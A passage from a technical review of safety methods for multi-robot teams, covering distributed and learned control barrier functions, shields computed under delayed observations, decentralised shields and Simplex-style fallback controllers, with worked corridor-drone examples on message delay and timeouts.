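A single barrier function for the whole team would require every agent to know every other agent's state and action. *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays* (Ballotta and Talak, 2024) defines a distributed version. Agent i collects the relative states of the neighbours close enough to affect its safety in a vector wᵢ, and all agents evaluate the same function h(wᵢ). The function must be non-negative exactly when agent i is safe, and the agents in the neighbourhood must have actions that satisfy the barrier condition. Ballotta and Talak prove that if the condition holds in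 every neighbourhood, the whole team stays safe, even when an agent's neighbours change.

The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly. Another difficulty is that ḣ depends on the neighbours' actions, which they choose at the same moment. The agents could exchange proposals until they agree, but this would take several rounds of messages for every action. Ballotta and Talak instead train a network to choose an action without negotiation.

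They also derive a minimum communication range, which for collision avoidance is just the collision distance. That range might be enough for vehicles that can stop instantly, but the corridor drones need 7.25 m even with fresh messages.

### Fitting barrier and controller together

Both papers train one network for the barrier h and another for the controller π, using a loss of this form:

L = Σ_safe [ε − h]⁺ + Σ_unsafe [ε + h]⁺ + Σ_all [ε − ḣ − αh]⁺ + c‖π − target‖

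The notation [z]⁺ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The first two sums push h above ε on safe samples and below −ε on unsafe ones, and the third penalises violations of the barrier condition. With ε at 0.02, an unsafe sample with h = 0.3 adds 0.32 to the loss, and one with h = −0.05 adds nothing. The training program estimates ḣ from the change in h over one simulated step. Since this change also depends on the neighbours' actions, training adjusts their behaviour too, and the agents can learn to make room for each other.

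The last term keeps the controller close to a target action. In Ballotta and Talak's version, the target comes from a nominal controller that drives straight to the goal. Zhang and colleagues found that this choice makes the terms of the loss conflict, because the nominal action sometimes causes a collision. They instead use the solution of the quadratic program, computed with the latest h, as the target. This action already meets the barrier condition, so the whole loss can approach zero.

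The labels must also account for collisions that have not happened yet but are already unavoidable. For example, two corridor drones 7 m apart at full speed can no longer stay 1 m apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore label a state safe only if the current controller avoids collisions for the next T steps. They label collisions unsafe and leave the remaining states unlabelled. For vehicles with momentum, T is 32 steps, or 0.96 seconds. Shortening T to four steps lowered the safety rate.

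Even a look-ahead of 0.96 seconds would be too short for the corridor drones, which need 1.25 seconds to stop. If they start 7 m apart and brake fully, they are still 1.09 m apart after 0.96 seconds, so the starting state would count as safe, but they come to rest 0.75 m apart. The look-ahead should be longer than the longest stopping time.

### Training with 8 agents, testing with 1,024

Zhang and colleagues call their function h a graph control barrier function. Its inputs are an agent's state and the states of its nearest neighbours, up to the largest number that can fit within sensing range without a collision. A neighbour exactly at the edge of that range must not affect h or its gradient, so that h does not jump when agents come into view.

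Their theorem covers teams of any size. Suppose h satisfies the barrier condition in every possible neighbourhood, and the team is free of collisions whenever h is non-negative for all agents. Then a team that starts with non-negative values stays free of collisions as long as its actions meet the condition. Adding a distant agent does not change existing neighbourhoods, so the same function can be used for 8 agents or 1,024. ReBAR-MA, by comparison, needs a new proof when an eleventh agent is added. But the theorem requires the condition to hold in every neighbourhood, and training with eight agents will not produce all the crowded neighbourhoods that can occur with a thousand.

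Training took about three hours on one graphics card, with eight agents and eight obstacles. Zhang and colleagues then tested five kinds of simulated vehicle, repeating each test 96 times. With 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of agents reached their goals without a collision in both environments tested. The overall safety rate in tests with more than 1,000 agents was above 80%.

The number of agents is a poor measure of how hard these tests were, because the space also grew. Dividing the number of agents by the area or volume gives the following densities:

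| Setting | Agents | Agents per unit area (2D) | Agents per unit volume (3D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Largest test with obstacles | 1,024 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Largest test without obstacles | 1,024 | 4 or 16 | 16 |

The 98% result therefore comes from teams at most twice as dense as those in training, and the three-dimensional team was sparser than in training. The tests without obstacles are better evidence that the controller handles crowding.

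Zhang and colleagues also report safety as the share of agents that avoid collisions, whereas most of the field reports the share of episodes without any. A safety rate of 80% therefore means that one agent in five collided. With 1,024 agents, even at a rate of 98%, about 20 agents could collide in every episode, so no episode would be collision-free.

The paper's "analysis of time delay" measures how much longer agents take to reach their goals than they would under the nominal controller, which ignores collisions. It does not address message delays. With 1,024 agents, about 90% arrived within ten times the nominal time. Some never arrive because they block each other, and neither the barrier nor the nominal controller resolves such deadlocks.

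In 32 flights, six small quadrotors swapped places without a collision. If the flights were independent, the collision probability per flight could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. A laptop received all the drones' state estimates and computed their commands 50 times a second, so these flights did not test late messages between drones.

### True barriers and trained candidates

The theorems apply to a function that meets the barrier condition everywhere, but training produces a candidate that met it only approximately, and only on the sampled states. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying their networks would be "difficult, if not impossible", and Ballotta and Talak leave verification to future work.

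Checking more samples still leaves room for violations. If an engineer tests 10,000 random states and finds no violation of the condition, up to about 0.03% of states could still violate it, at 95% confidence. Ten agents acting every 0.03 seconds make 20,000 decisions a minute. If flights visit states as often as the sampling does, up to six of those decisions could fall in violating states. Most would probably not lead to a collision, but the proof would no longer apply.

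The candidate can also fall short because the condition applies to continuous time, while the controller holds each action for a full step. In addition, the graph barrier must completely ignore a neighbour at the edge of sensing range. Zhang and colleagues use attention weights for this and observed them approaching zero at that distance, but their formula always gives a positive number, so the requirement can hold only approximately.

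*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned barrier-based correction to a finished policy and claims a theoretical guarantee of "zero-violation" safety, but its results list a violation rate of 3.3%. This is far better than the uncorrected policy's 31.2%, though a constrained learning method without any barrier achieved 2.3% while reaching fewer goals. The paper defines the violation rate as one minus the arrival rate, which would be 17%, so it is unclear what the reported rate counts.

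A verifier would have to check the condition over every neighbourhood to prove that a candidate barrier function is valid. The mixed-integer methods used for reachability could in principle do this for simple ReLU networks, but both of these barrier networks use attention, which those methods cannot represent exactly.

For simple vehicles, a barrier derived by hand may be the better choice. Zhang and colleagues tested one that, like the corridor formula, accounts for braking distance, and its safety rate was close to 100%. But agents braked as hard as they could whenever no action met all the constraints, and few reached their goals.

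### The two drones with an old position

Even a true barrier function fails if its input is out of date. Suppose that both corridor drones are flying at 5 m/s and each measures a gap of 9 m, using a position for the other that is 0.4 seconds old. The undelayed barrier gives

h = 9 − 1 − 6.25 = 1.75 m

so the drones seem to have room to spare. Deducting the 2 m that the other drone may have covered in those 0.4 seconds gives

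h = 9 − 2 − 1 − 6.25 = −0.25 m

and even full braking may then leave them only 0.75 m apart.

The correct value is 1.75 m if the other drone began braking when it sent the message, because its stopping point was then already fixed, and −0.25 m if it has kept its speed since. A worst-case proof has to use the lower value, which makes each drone cautious even when the other is already stopping. Predicting the other drone's motion could recover some of the lost margin, but the proof would then need a bound on the prediction error.

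### Predicting where the neighbours are now

Ballotta and Talak train a network to make this prediction. At each step t, robot j broadcasts its state, its previous action and the time:

Iⱼ(t) = {xⱼ(t), uⱼ(t − 1), t}

The sender cannot send its current action because it has not chosen one yet. The receiver looks up its own state and action from the time of the message, subtracts the sender's, and attaches the message age. A recurrent network takes the recent messages from that sender and estimates the present relative state, which the controller uses in place of the true one. The training loss divides the prediction error by the size of the true relative state. An error of 0.05 therefore counts ten times as much at a distance of 0.1 as at a distance of 1, which suits collision avoidance.

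Ballotta and Talak found that training the predictor, barrier and controller all at once failed. For the simpler of their two robot models, it worked to alternate ten updates of the predictor with ten of the barrier and controller. The predictor then learns from robots whose behaviour stays the same for a while, and the controller learns to work with a predictor of fixed quality. They still computed ḣ from the true states during this alternating training, because it gave better results. For a car-like model, they first trained the controller without delays and then added a predictor to the finished controller. The barrier network is used only in training, so the robots never have to compute it.

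The simulation contains ten robots in a square with sides of 3 units. Two robots collide when their centres come within 0.1 units, and they can communicate when they are within 1 unit. Each message takes a random number of 0.03-second steps to arrive, drawn from a Poisson distribution whose mean is a constant c times the number of robots in range. Ballotta and Talak ran 100 tests per setting and measured the share of episodes without a collision.

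When messages arrived instantly, the simple robots never collided, even with 20 of them sharing the space. The safety rate of the car-like robots fluctuated but stayed above 80%. Delays made the controller that ignored them much less safe, and the predictor recovered a sizeable part of the loss for both types of robot. Ballotta and Talak plot these safety rates without listing the values, so the exact gain is hard to state.

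In the comparison for the simple robots, the controller with a predictor had also trained under delays, while the one without had not, so part of the gain may come from the training. The comparison for the car-like model isolates the effect of prediction better, since both versions use a controller trained without delays. For that model, however, Ballotta and Talak call prediction "a serious bottleneck" for safety.

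#### Why a crowd also means older messages

Adding robots to the same square makes collisions more likely. It also makes messages older, because each robot shares the channel with more neighbours. If robots are spread at random, each has about 2.3 others in range in a team of ten and 4.9 in a team of 20. With c at 0.8, this raises the mean delay from 1.8 steps to 3.9, so a predictor trained with ten robots has to handle delays that were rare in its training data. In the tests, doubling the number of robots did little harm with c at 0.2 but reduced safety at 0.5 and 0.8.

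An age limit makes this worse, because the simple robots discard every message more than five steps (0.15 seconds) old. With the average numbers of neighbours above, about 1% of messages would exceed this limit in a team of ten and about 20% in a team of 20.

When a robot has no recent message from a neighbour, it removes that neighbour from the controller's input. If no neighbours remain, the correction is zero and the robot drives straight towards its goal. Losing several messages in a row could therefore switch off collision avoidance while another robot is close by. The experiments do not include lost messages, so they do not show how often this would happen. A safer design would keep the neighbour in the input, with growing uncertainty about its position, or make the robot slow down.

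Even when the learned controller is safe, the robots come to rest slightly away from their goals, and further away when delays are longer, because its correction is rarely exactly zero. Switching to the nominal controller whenever the predicted barrier condition held brought almost all the robots to their goals, but with more collisions.

### Barrier functionals

Control theory has a more direct way to put delay into a barrier. A barrier functional takes as its input the whole trajectory over the last Δ seconds, where an ordinary barrier function takes only the present state. Pan, Ren and Sun (2023), in *Multiple Control Functionals for Interconnected Time-Delay Systems*, extend this idea to several connected systems. For each system i they use a functional with two parts:

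Bᵢ(φ) = Bᵢ₁(φ(0)) + Bᵢ₂(φ)

Here φ is the recent trajectory of all the systems, and φ(0), its latest point, is their present state. Bᵢ grows without bound as system i approaches the edge of its safe set, so the condition restricts how fast Bᵢ may *rise*. The maximum rate also depends on how close the other systems are to the edges of their own safe sets. Pan and colleagues prove that every system stays safe under a further condition that keeps these mutual influences small enough.

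Despite its name, this result deals with delays in the physics, where the past motion of one system affects the present motion of another. It does not solve the problem of late messages, because the controller needs its neighbours' present states as well as their histories to evaluate the condition. Ballotta and Talak make the same objection to earlier barrier functionals. If Bᵢ₁ depends on a neighbour whose latest known position is 0.4 seconds old, the drone could not compute it. The corridor barrier with the 2 m deduction needs only the drone's own present state and the neighbour's old position, both of which the drone has.

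In the simulation by Pan and colleagues, four robots with delays of up to 0.5 seconds steer around five fixed obstacles. All the barriers concern the obstacles, so this simulation does not test collision avoidance between robots either. The printed formula for the obstacles is positive inside them and negative outside, so its sign is apparently reversed.

### When neighbours require opposite actions

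With several neighbours, an agent may have no action that satisfies every constraint. Suppose drone A is flying along the corridor behind C, which is slowing down, and B is following A closely. A must brake at 3 m/s² or more to stay clear of C, but at no more than 2 m/s² to stay clear of B. Each constraint is reasonable on its own, but the quadratic program has no solution that satisfies both.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) shows with simulated air taxis that keeping each pair of agents in its safe set does not guarantee the safety of the group. Two taxis avoid each other from a given starting position. When a third joins, every pair still starts in its own safe set, yet the taxis come too close. Such starting states are known as leaky corners, and finding them exactly would require a new analysis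 for each combination of agents. A barrier over the whole neighbourhood, as in GCBF+, could exclude them, but Choi and colleagues point out that nobody has examined how learned barriers handle several constraints at once.

Their own method tries to prevent these situations. It begins with two calculations for a pair of agents. The first gives the closest distance the pair will reach if both do their best to avoid each other, and the barrier is this distance minus the required separation. The second assumes the worst possible behaviour from the neighbour and gives the conflict range, the distance beyond which an agent can always stay safe. For the small quadrotors in the study, the required separation is 0.5 m and the conflict range is 1 m.

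Choi and colleagues prove that an agent can avoid all its neighbours if every pair is in its safe set and at most one neighbour is within the conflict range. The agent cooperates with that neighbour, and the others can keep clear whatever the agent does. The controller applies this result in three layers:

1. A learned policy steers towards the goal. During training it loses reward when more than one neighbour is within the conflict range and approaching.
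2. A selection rule finds the neighbour with the lowest barrier value.
3. A filter changes the action as little as possible to satisfy the constraint for that neighbour.

Choi and colleagues trained their controller with four simulated quadrotors and tested it on teams of eight. In 25 episodes, the drones were never closer than the required separation. With a learned barrier method and with a conventional barrier filter, the drones were too close in about 9% of the recorded data.

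The air taxis were harder to keep apart because they cannot stop in the air. With 16 taxis in two crossing corridors, the layered method cut average travel time by a third compared with a policy trained without safety measures. Near-collisions hardly changed, making up 0.056% of the recorded data compared with 0.058% for that policy.

The proof covers one agent at a time and does not rule out interference between that agent's neighbours, so Choi and colleagues claim a guarantee only for pairs of agents.

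Late messages would weaken even that guarantee. In the cooperative version of the filter, both agents solve the same program, using their relative state and both proposed actions, and each carries out its own part of the solution. If each has an old position for the other, they solve different programs, and their combined actions may not be safe. A second version assumes the neighbour takes the worst action, so it does not need the neighbour's proposed action, but it still needs the current relative state. Choi and colleagues did not analyse how communication limits affect the filter, and a motion-capture system supplied the positions in their flights.

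Other methods divide each joint constraint between the agents, for example by making each responsible for half of the required change in h. *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies* (Cheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that such divisions can make agents more cautious than necessary. In its method, neighbours keep adjusting the division by exchanging extra variables, and each constraint fades in or out smoothly as a link appears or disappears. The proof relies on these variables settling much faster than the agents move, which would be difficult to achieve if the messages carrying them were late.

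## Correcting unsafe actions while the system runs

A barrier filter needs a formula for the safe set, which can be hard to find. A shield needs only a finite reference model. Before the flight, a program uses this model to work out which actions are safe in each state. During the flight, the shield looks up each action the learned controller chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. Koenighofer et al. (2024) call this post-shielding in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In pre-shielding, the controller can choose only from a list of safe actions.

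### A game between the agent and its surroundings

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to compute a shield, which is to solve a game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses an input i, such as which way a pedestrian steps. The agent then chooses an action a, and the game moves from state s to state E(s, i, a). The environment wins if the game ever reaches an unsafe state.

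A program solves the game by starting with all the safe states, W₀, and repeatedly removing those that the agent cannot defend:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : for every input i, some action a gives E(s, i, a) in Wₖ}

The first round removes states from which the environment can force a violation in one step, the second removes those from which it can do so in two, and so on. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set W contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield permits every action that keeps the game in W, so it intervenes only at the last moment when it can still keep the agent safe.

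### Adding delay to the game

When information is late, the last moment at which a correction can guarantee safety comes earlier. Suppose a drone shares a two-lane corridor with a cart that can change lanes at every step. If the drone can react to each of the cart's moves, it can fly alongside the cart by always taking the other lane. If the information is one step late, the drone has to choose its lane before it knows the cart's move, and may choose the wrong one. It then can't guarantee avoiding a collision once it is beside the cart or too close to stop before drawing level.

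Cano Córdoba and colleagues compute a shield for a worst-case delay of δ steps as follows:

1. Solve the game without delay.
2. Add a memory of the last δ actions, as in the delayed models described earlier. The shield judges the next action from these and the newest available state, which is δ steps old.
3. Increase the delay one step at a time. Solve the game for a delay of one step, remove every state that the agent cannot keep safe, solve the smaller game for two steps, and continue up to δ. A state that is lost at one delay is also lost at every longer delay, so this removes no state that a later round needs.
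4. Choose a safe replacement for each unsafe action.

Step 3 keeps the calculation manageable in practice, although the worst-case cost still grows exponentially with δ.

For step 4, Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested two ways of scoring states. The controllability of a state is the longest delay at which the agent can still keep the system safe when starting from that state, and its robustness is the smallest number of steps to an unsafe state. Since the current state is uncertain, the shield considers every state the system could have reached by now and picks the safe action with the highest average score. All the candidate actions are safe, so the score affects only how often the shield will have to intervene later. Both scores usually led to the same action, and robustness takes less computation.

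### Tests in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless version of its standard driver. Each step lasted 0.5 seconds, and the car could accelerate, brake or coast. The game modelled the car with weaker brakes and stronger acceleration than it had in the simulator.

In one scenario, the car approached an uncontrolled junction at the same time as another car, which could accelerate or brake freely. No collisions occurred in any of the situations tested. With no delay, the shield braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it braked earlier and often switched on and off because the worst case it allowed for did not occur. The paper defines a collision as both cars being equally far from the crossing. This would include two cars still 50 m away on different roads, so a reviewer should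 ask which definition the program used.

In the other scenario, pedestrians near a crosswalk could move 1 m in any direction per step. With a delay of three steps, a pedestrian could be anywhere within 3 m of the last observed position, so the shield started braking further away.

The pedestrian shields took 0.8, 9, 34 and 119 seconds to compute for delays of zero, one, two and three steps. The junction shields took 13, 48 and 167 seconds for delays of one, two and three steps. After the first step, each extra step of delay multiplied the time by about 3.5 to 3.8, slightly more than the number of actions the car can choose from. A δ of 0.64 seconds spans two of these long steps, but seven steps at ten steps a second. At the same rate of growth, the pedestrian shield for seven steps would take about five hours to compute, and the finer grid of positions that shorter steps require would add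 to that.

In the pedestrian tests, the car occasionally entered states for which the shield had no safe action. This should not happen, because a shield permits only actions that lead to states with a safe continuation. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute it to the rounding of positions and speeds. For example, a car at 5 m/s covers 2.5 m in a step, but the model represents distance only in multiples of 2 m. No violation followed, but the guarantee does not cover movements that the model leaves out. A stricter model would allow for both 2 m and 4 m in this example. The shield also needs a default action for such states, such as full braking, and should record every use of it.

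The harm from delay is clearest in a third test, in which a robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it. With the robustness score, the robot collected 42.5 treasures in 2,000 steps without delay and 26.8 with a delay of three steps. Interventions rose from 91 to 122.

### Early, reordered and lost messages

The delayed game assumes that observations arrive in order and at most δ steps late. Real messages may break these assumptions in several ways, which affect the guarantee differently.

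A message that arrives early is harmless if the shield holds it until it is exactly δ steps old. Using it at once and switching to a shield computed for a shorter delay can be unsafe. In the corridor example, the undelayed shield would let the drone draw level with the cart after a fresh message. If the next message is a step late, the drone is in a state from which it cannot guarantee safety.

Holding messages also restores their order, if each carries the time of its measurement. Without timestamps, the shield could treat an old position as a newer one, and the guarantee would fail even if no message is more than δ steps late.

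A lost message is worse than a late one because the shield may never receive the state it needs. If each message repeats the sender's last few states, a later message can supply the missing ones. With a transmission time of d steps and at most m losses in a row, every state then arrives within d + m steps, so setting δ = d + m restores the guarantee. Longer runs of losses still require a fallback controller.

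### Dividing a shield between agents

A single shield for the whole team would need every agent's state and proposed action at every step. Without a central computer to collect this information, each agent needs a local shield, and every combination of actions that the local shields permit must be safe.

Suppose two drones meet head-on and each can pass on its own left or right:

| | B passes on its right | B passes on its left |
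|---|---|---|
| **A passes on its right** | safe | collision |
| **A passes on its left** | collision | safe |

A central shield could permit both safe combinations of directions. But if A's local shield permits both directions, neither is safe for B, so the designer has to choose one combination in advance, as traffic law does, and give up the other.

In other situations, the number of safe combinations lost depends on how the designer divides the permitted actions between the agents. If two drones, A and B, reach a gap wide enough for only one, each can go or wait, and the only unsafe combination is both going. A local shield that permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other drone does would make both wait forever. If only B must always wait, A can go or wait, and two of the three safe combinations remain.

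### Four ways to build local shields

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) split a central shield among the agents in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. For each situation, their algorithm picks one safe joint action, then tries to add actions for each agent in turn. It accepts an addition only if every resulting combination is safe. If it started with both drones waiting at the gap, it would add "go" for A and then reject it for B, which gives A right of way.

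A local shield must also track its own internal state without being told what the other agents did, so the algorithm rejects additions that would make this state ambiguous. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* (Tripakis and Amato, 2024), agents with these shields had no collisions in training or evaluation, compared with thousands in training without shields. They also earned about as much reward as agents with a central shield. The method requires all agents to derive the same safety-relevant description of the scene, such as their relative positions.

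*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) removes this requirement. An agent that cannot distinguish two states needs an action that is permitted in both. In one of the paper's examples, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. The team is safe if agent 2 always takes the same action and agent 1 adapts to the state. If agent 1's action were fixed instead, agent 2 would have to adapt without knowing which state it was in.

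The number of such choices grows exponentially with the number of states, so Melcer and colleagues encode them as a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. The general problem is undecidable, and the method sometimes reports failure even when a shield exists. Tripakis and Amato note that letting the shields use a limited history of observations helps but makes them slower to compute.

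*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) computes local shields for the agents without ever computing a central one. It uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent's safety proof can assume behaviour that other agents' shields enforce. The main example is a platoon in which each car must stay more than 0 m and less than 200 m behind the car in front. A car cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, and a hit would leave it standing still and unable to keep its own distance. A car with another behind it can therefore have a local shield only if it may assume that the car behind keeps its distance, which that car's shield guarantees. The rearmost car needs no such assumption, and every other car relies on the one behind it, so the argument is not circular.

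Brorholt and colleagues computed a central shield for three cars and a maximum distance of 50 m in 78 minutes, and a distributed one in 3 seconds. With the full 200 m, they stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. One local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten. They observed no violations in the evaluation. They call it "an art" to choose the guarantees and their order, which has to be done by hand.

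*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) adds memory to local shields. An engineer writes a short program that specifies the allowed transitions between joint states. A compiler turns it into one state machine per agent, which tracks every joint state consistent with that agent's observations so far. The shield permits only actions that are safe in all of those states. With a suitable program, even two agents that see only their own cell can reach their targets by following a fixed schedule.

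Yang and Yoshida tested the shields on small, crowded grids with agents that chose at random among the permitted actions. The shields prevented all collisions, where a collision means agents occupying the same cell, not swapping places. With two agents that could see two cells in each direction, a permissive shield let both reach their targets in 93% of runs. With three agents that could see only one cell in each direction, on a grid with seven free cells, all three reached their targets in 26% of runs, and in 41% a shield ran out of actions it could guarantee were safe. A more cautious shield always had a safe action, but mostly because it kept the agents where they were, and all of them reached their targets in at most 5.5% of runs.

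In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) allow agents' promises to depend on each other in a circle. A contract contains one promise per agent, and a program checks the promises together by the same kind of repeated removal that solves a shield game. In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner may enter because the others have promised to stay. If they were free to leave, a shield would keep the runner out. Before training, the program collects contracts that pass the check. During training, the learning algorithm tries them and increasingly uses those that earn the team more reward.

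In three of the six test environments, no local shields could guarantee safety regardless of what the other agents did, but contracts made safe local shields possible. In the other three, contracts improved on ordinary local shields, and the reward approached that of a shielded central controller. When two drones meet head-on, a contract still cannot allow both safe combinations of actions, but it can allow the one that suits the task better.

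| Construction | What it assumes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Melcer and colleagues, 2022 | All agents derive the same description of the scene | Some safe actions of agents without right of way |
| Melcer and colleagues, 2024 | A model of what each agent can observe in each state | Actions that are unsafe in any state that looks the same; may find no shield |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Hand-chosen promises in a fixed order; current local measurements | Safe combinations that need further coordination |
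| Yang and Yoshida | A hand-written program; observations without delay | Often most movement, or the shield itself when views are narrow |
| Adalat and colleagues | A fully observable game; each agent can work out its own permitted actions | Combinations that no contract in the library permits |

All of these methods need a hand-written model. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis train the shield instead, but only for teams in which every agent sees everything.

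### Delay and partial view together

None of these constructions handles late observations and a partial view together. The shields of Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow for delay, but they protect one agent that eventually learns the whole state. The others divide the enforcement of safety among several agents but do not model late information. Melcer and colleagues cite earlier methods for enforcing safety under communication limits or delays, including one for path-finding agents, but those methods still need some communication.

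Delay could make a shield that is split between drones fail even if each local shield works correctly. For example, the local shields might make drones A and B both pass on the right in one state and both pass on the left in another, perhaps because of a pillar. If a late message makes A act on the first state and B on the second, A passes on its right and B on its left, and they collide.

If the delay is bounded, an engineer could in principle combine the two problems by adding the messages in transit to the state and defining each agent's observation as its own position, its recent actions and the latest message it has received. The 2024 method of Melcer and colleagues requires the permitted actions to be safe for every combination of observations that a state allows, which would include cases where A and B have conflicting information.

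The main obstacle is again the size of the model. On a grid like Farooq and Iqbal's, storing one more previous position for each of two drones multiplies the number of states by up to 25. Old messages also make more states look alike, so there is less likely to be one action that is safe in all of them.

### Switching to a fallback controller

A simpler form of correction temporarily replaces the whole controller. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, a decision module normally lets a complex, unverified controller run the system, but switches to a fallback controller when the system gets close to an unsafe state. The engineer has to verify only the decision module and the fallback. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends this to systems made of several components, whose contracts together imply that the whole system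 is safe.

A vehicle that is still safe may already be unable to stop in time. The decision module therefore has to keep the system in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe forever. The original design has one plant and one decision module, so it makes no assumption about neighbours. The system's own measurements have to be current, or the engineer has to shrink the recoverable set to allow for their age.

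*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives every agent its own decision module and fallback controller. For each pair of neighbours, a barrier function h measures how far the pair is from an unrecoverable state. The decision module calculates λ, the most that h could fall in one control period if both agents took the worst possible actions. It switches to the fallback when h is below λ for any neighbour, and switches back when h is above mλ for all of them. Setting m greater than 1 keeps the agent from switching back and forth at every step.

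The safety proof works by induction over the control periods. If an agent's learned controller is steering, h was at least λ for each pair the agent forms with a neighbour, so even the worst actions leave those pairs recoverable for one more period. If both agents in a pair are using their fallbacks, each satisfies half of the barrier condition, so together they satisfy all of it. Every pair is therefore still recoverable at the next check, regardless of which agents have switched to their fallbacks.

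The argument assumes that the fallback always has an action that satisfies its half of the condition for every neighbour, which may not be true in a crowd. It also uses a λ calculated from the rate of change at the start of the period, but that rate can grow before the next check.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in three simulations, none of which used a neural network:

- Fifteen robots formed a flock by following simple rules. On their own, the rules let robots come too close several times. With the fallback, no pair did, and the flock settled after about 18 seconds instead of 40. The fallback was in control for 2.5% of the time.
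- Four ground rovers drove through a series of points on paths that would have collided. They kept a safe distance throughout.
- In a small power grid, the fallback kept the voltage at every node within its limits for the two seconds simulated.

### How fresh the neighbours' data must be

The distributed design assumes that each agent has its neighbours' exact current positions and velocities, and that all agents check them at the same moments. Both the decision module and the fallback use these data.

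The proof fails if two neighbours calculate different values of h. Suppose the two corridor drones fly towards each other at full speed, and both should brake when they are 7.25 m apart. A has current information and brakes on time. B's information is 0.4 seconds old, so its measured gap is 2 m too large and takes another 0.2 seconds to shrink to 7.25 m. B flies 1 m further in that time, which uses up the 1 m that should have remained between them when they stopped.

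The range formula for the corridor drones gives a rough estimate of how much delay the simulated teams could tolerate. The flocking robots detect neighbours within 4 units, must stay 2 apart, and have a top speed of 2.5 and a maximum braking rate of 5. For two robots approaching head-on, the formula allows data up to 0.15 seconds old, and the control period of 0.1 seconds uses most of that. The rovers are much slower relative to their sensing range and could tolerate almost 1.9 seconds. In both cases, the switching rule would have to subtract the distance a neighbour may have moved.

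### Storing a manoeuvre that is known to be safe

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that doesn't require the fallback controller to be verified in advance. At each step, the unverified controller proposes a command, and the fallback extends it into a sequence that should keep the team safe indefinitely, for example by bringing every agent to a stop. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, the module stores it and executes the first command. If it isn't, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last stored sequence. The team therefore always has a safe sequence to follow if it starts with one and the simulation model is accurate.

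In a test with 12 robots crossing a circle, the module rejected ten proposals, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required 1.7. In another test, 15 simulated F-16 aircraft crossed a circle with a fallback based on neural networks designed to avoid one other aircraft. Two aircraft collided when they followed the networks directly. With stored sequences, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, above the required 1,500.

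This version is not decentralised, because a single decision module checks the current state of all agents and commands all of them. It can handle bounded measurement errors by computing reachable sets, which took about 1.5 milliseconds for seven robots with position errors of up to 0.1 units. At their top speed of 2 units a second, the robots travel 0.1 units in 0.05 seconds, so the tested error would allow for positions up to 0.05 seconds old. Mehmood and colleagues do not model message delay.

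If the radio link fails, an agent can keep following a stored sequence, but the other agents may have moved on to a newer one. The module checked the newer sequence assuming that every agent would follow it, so an agent still following the old one could be in the way. The module could instead check all four combinations of old and new sequences for each pair of agents. If each agent may have missed up to the last m updates, each pair has (m + 1)² combinations.

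### Setting the message-age timeout

A team that depends on messages also needs a message-age timeout, which hands control to the fallback when the latest data from a neighbour reach a set age. The timeout must count age from when the data were measured, not from when they arrived.

The timeout, τ, has to leave enough time for the fallback to work. Let g be the gap between the corridor drones at the time of the measurement, and let tₛ be the time needed to notice the timeout and start braking. If both drones continue at full speed v, then

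τ = (g − D − v²/a) / 2v − tₛ

With v = 5 m/s, a = 4 m/s², D = 1 m and tₛ = 0.1 s, a message reporting the other drone 12 m away is valid for 0.375 s. At 20 m, it is valid for 1.175 s. At 8 m, the timeout is negative, so the drones should already be braking. Each drone can calculate its own timeout from each message, and both will then brake in time even if the link has failed in only one direction.

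A fixed timeout is simpler. If the safety argument allows for data up to δ old, the timeout τ can be at most δ − tₛ. With the earlier example's δ of 0.64 seconds and a tₛ of 0.1 seconds, the limit is 0.54 seconds. At that limit, with the example's message timing, the fallback first triggers after five lost messages in a row.

Whether this timeout is practical depends on the network. In the earlier burst model, with an average loss of 10%, a given link loses five messages in a row about five times a minute and is timed out about 4% of the time. If links fail independently, a drone with nine neighbours would have at least one timed-out link about 31% of the time. Raising the timeout would reduce these interruptions but invalidate the safety argument, so the engineer would have to lower the speed, increase the radio range or improve the link.

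A timeout also doesn't protect against a neighbour that has never been heard from, because there is no message age to measure. Only a speed limit set relative to the radio range protects against that.

### Fallbacks that work without messages

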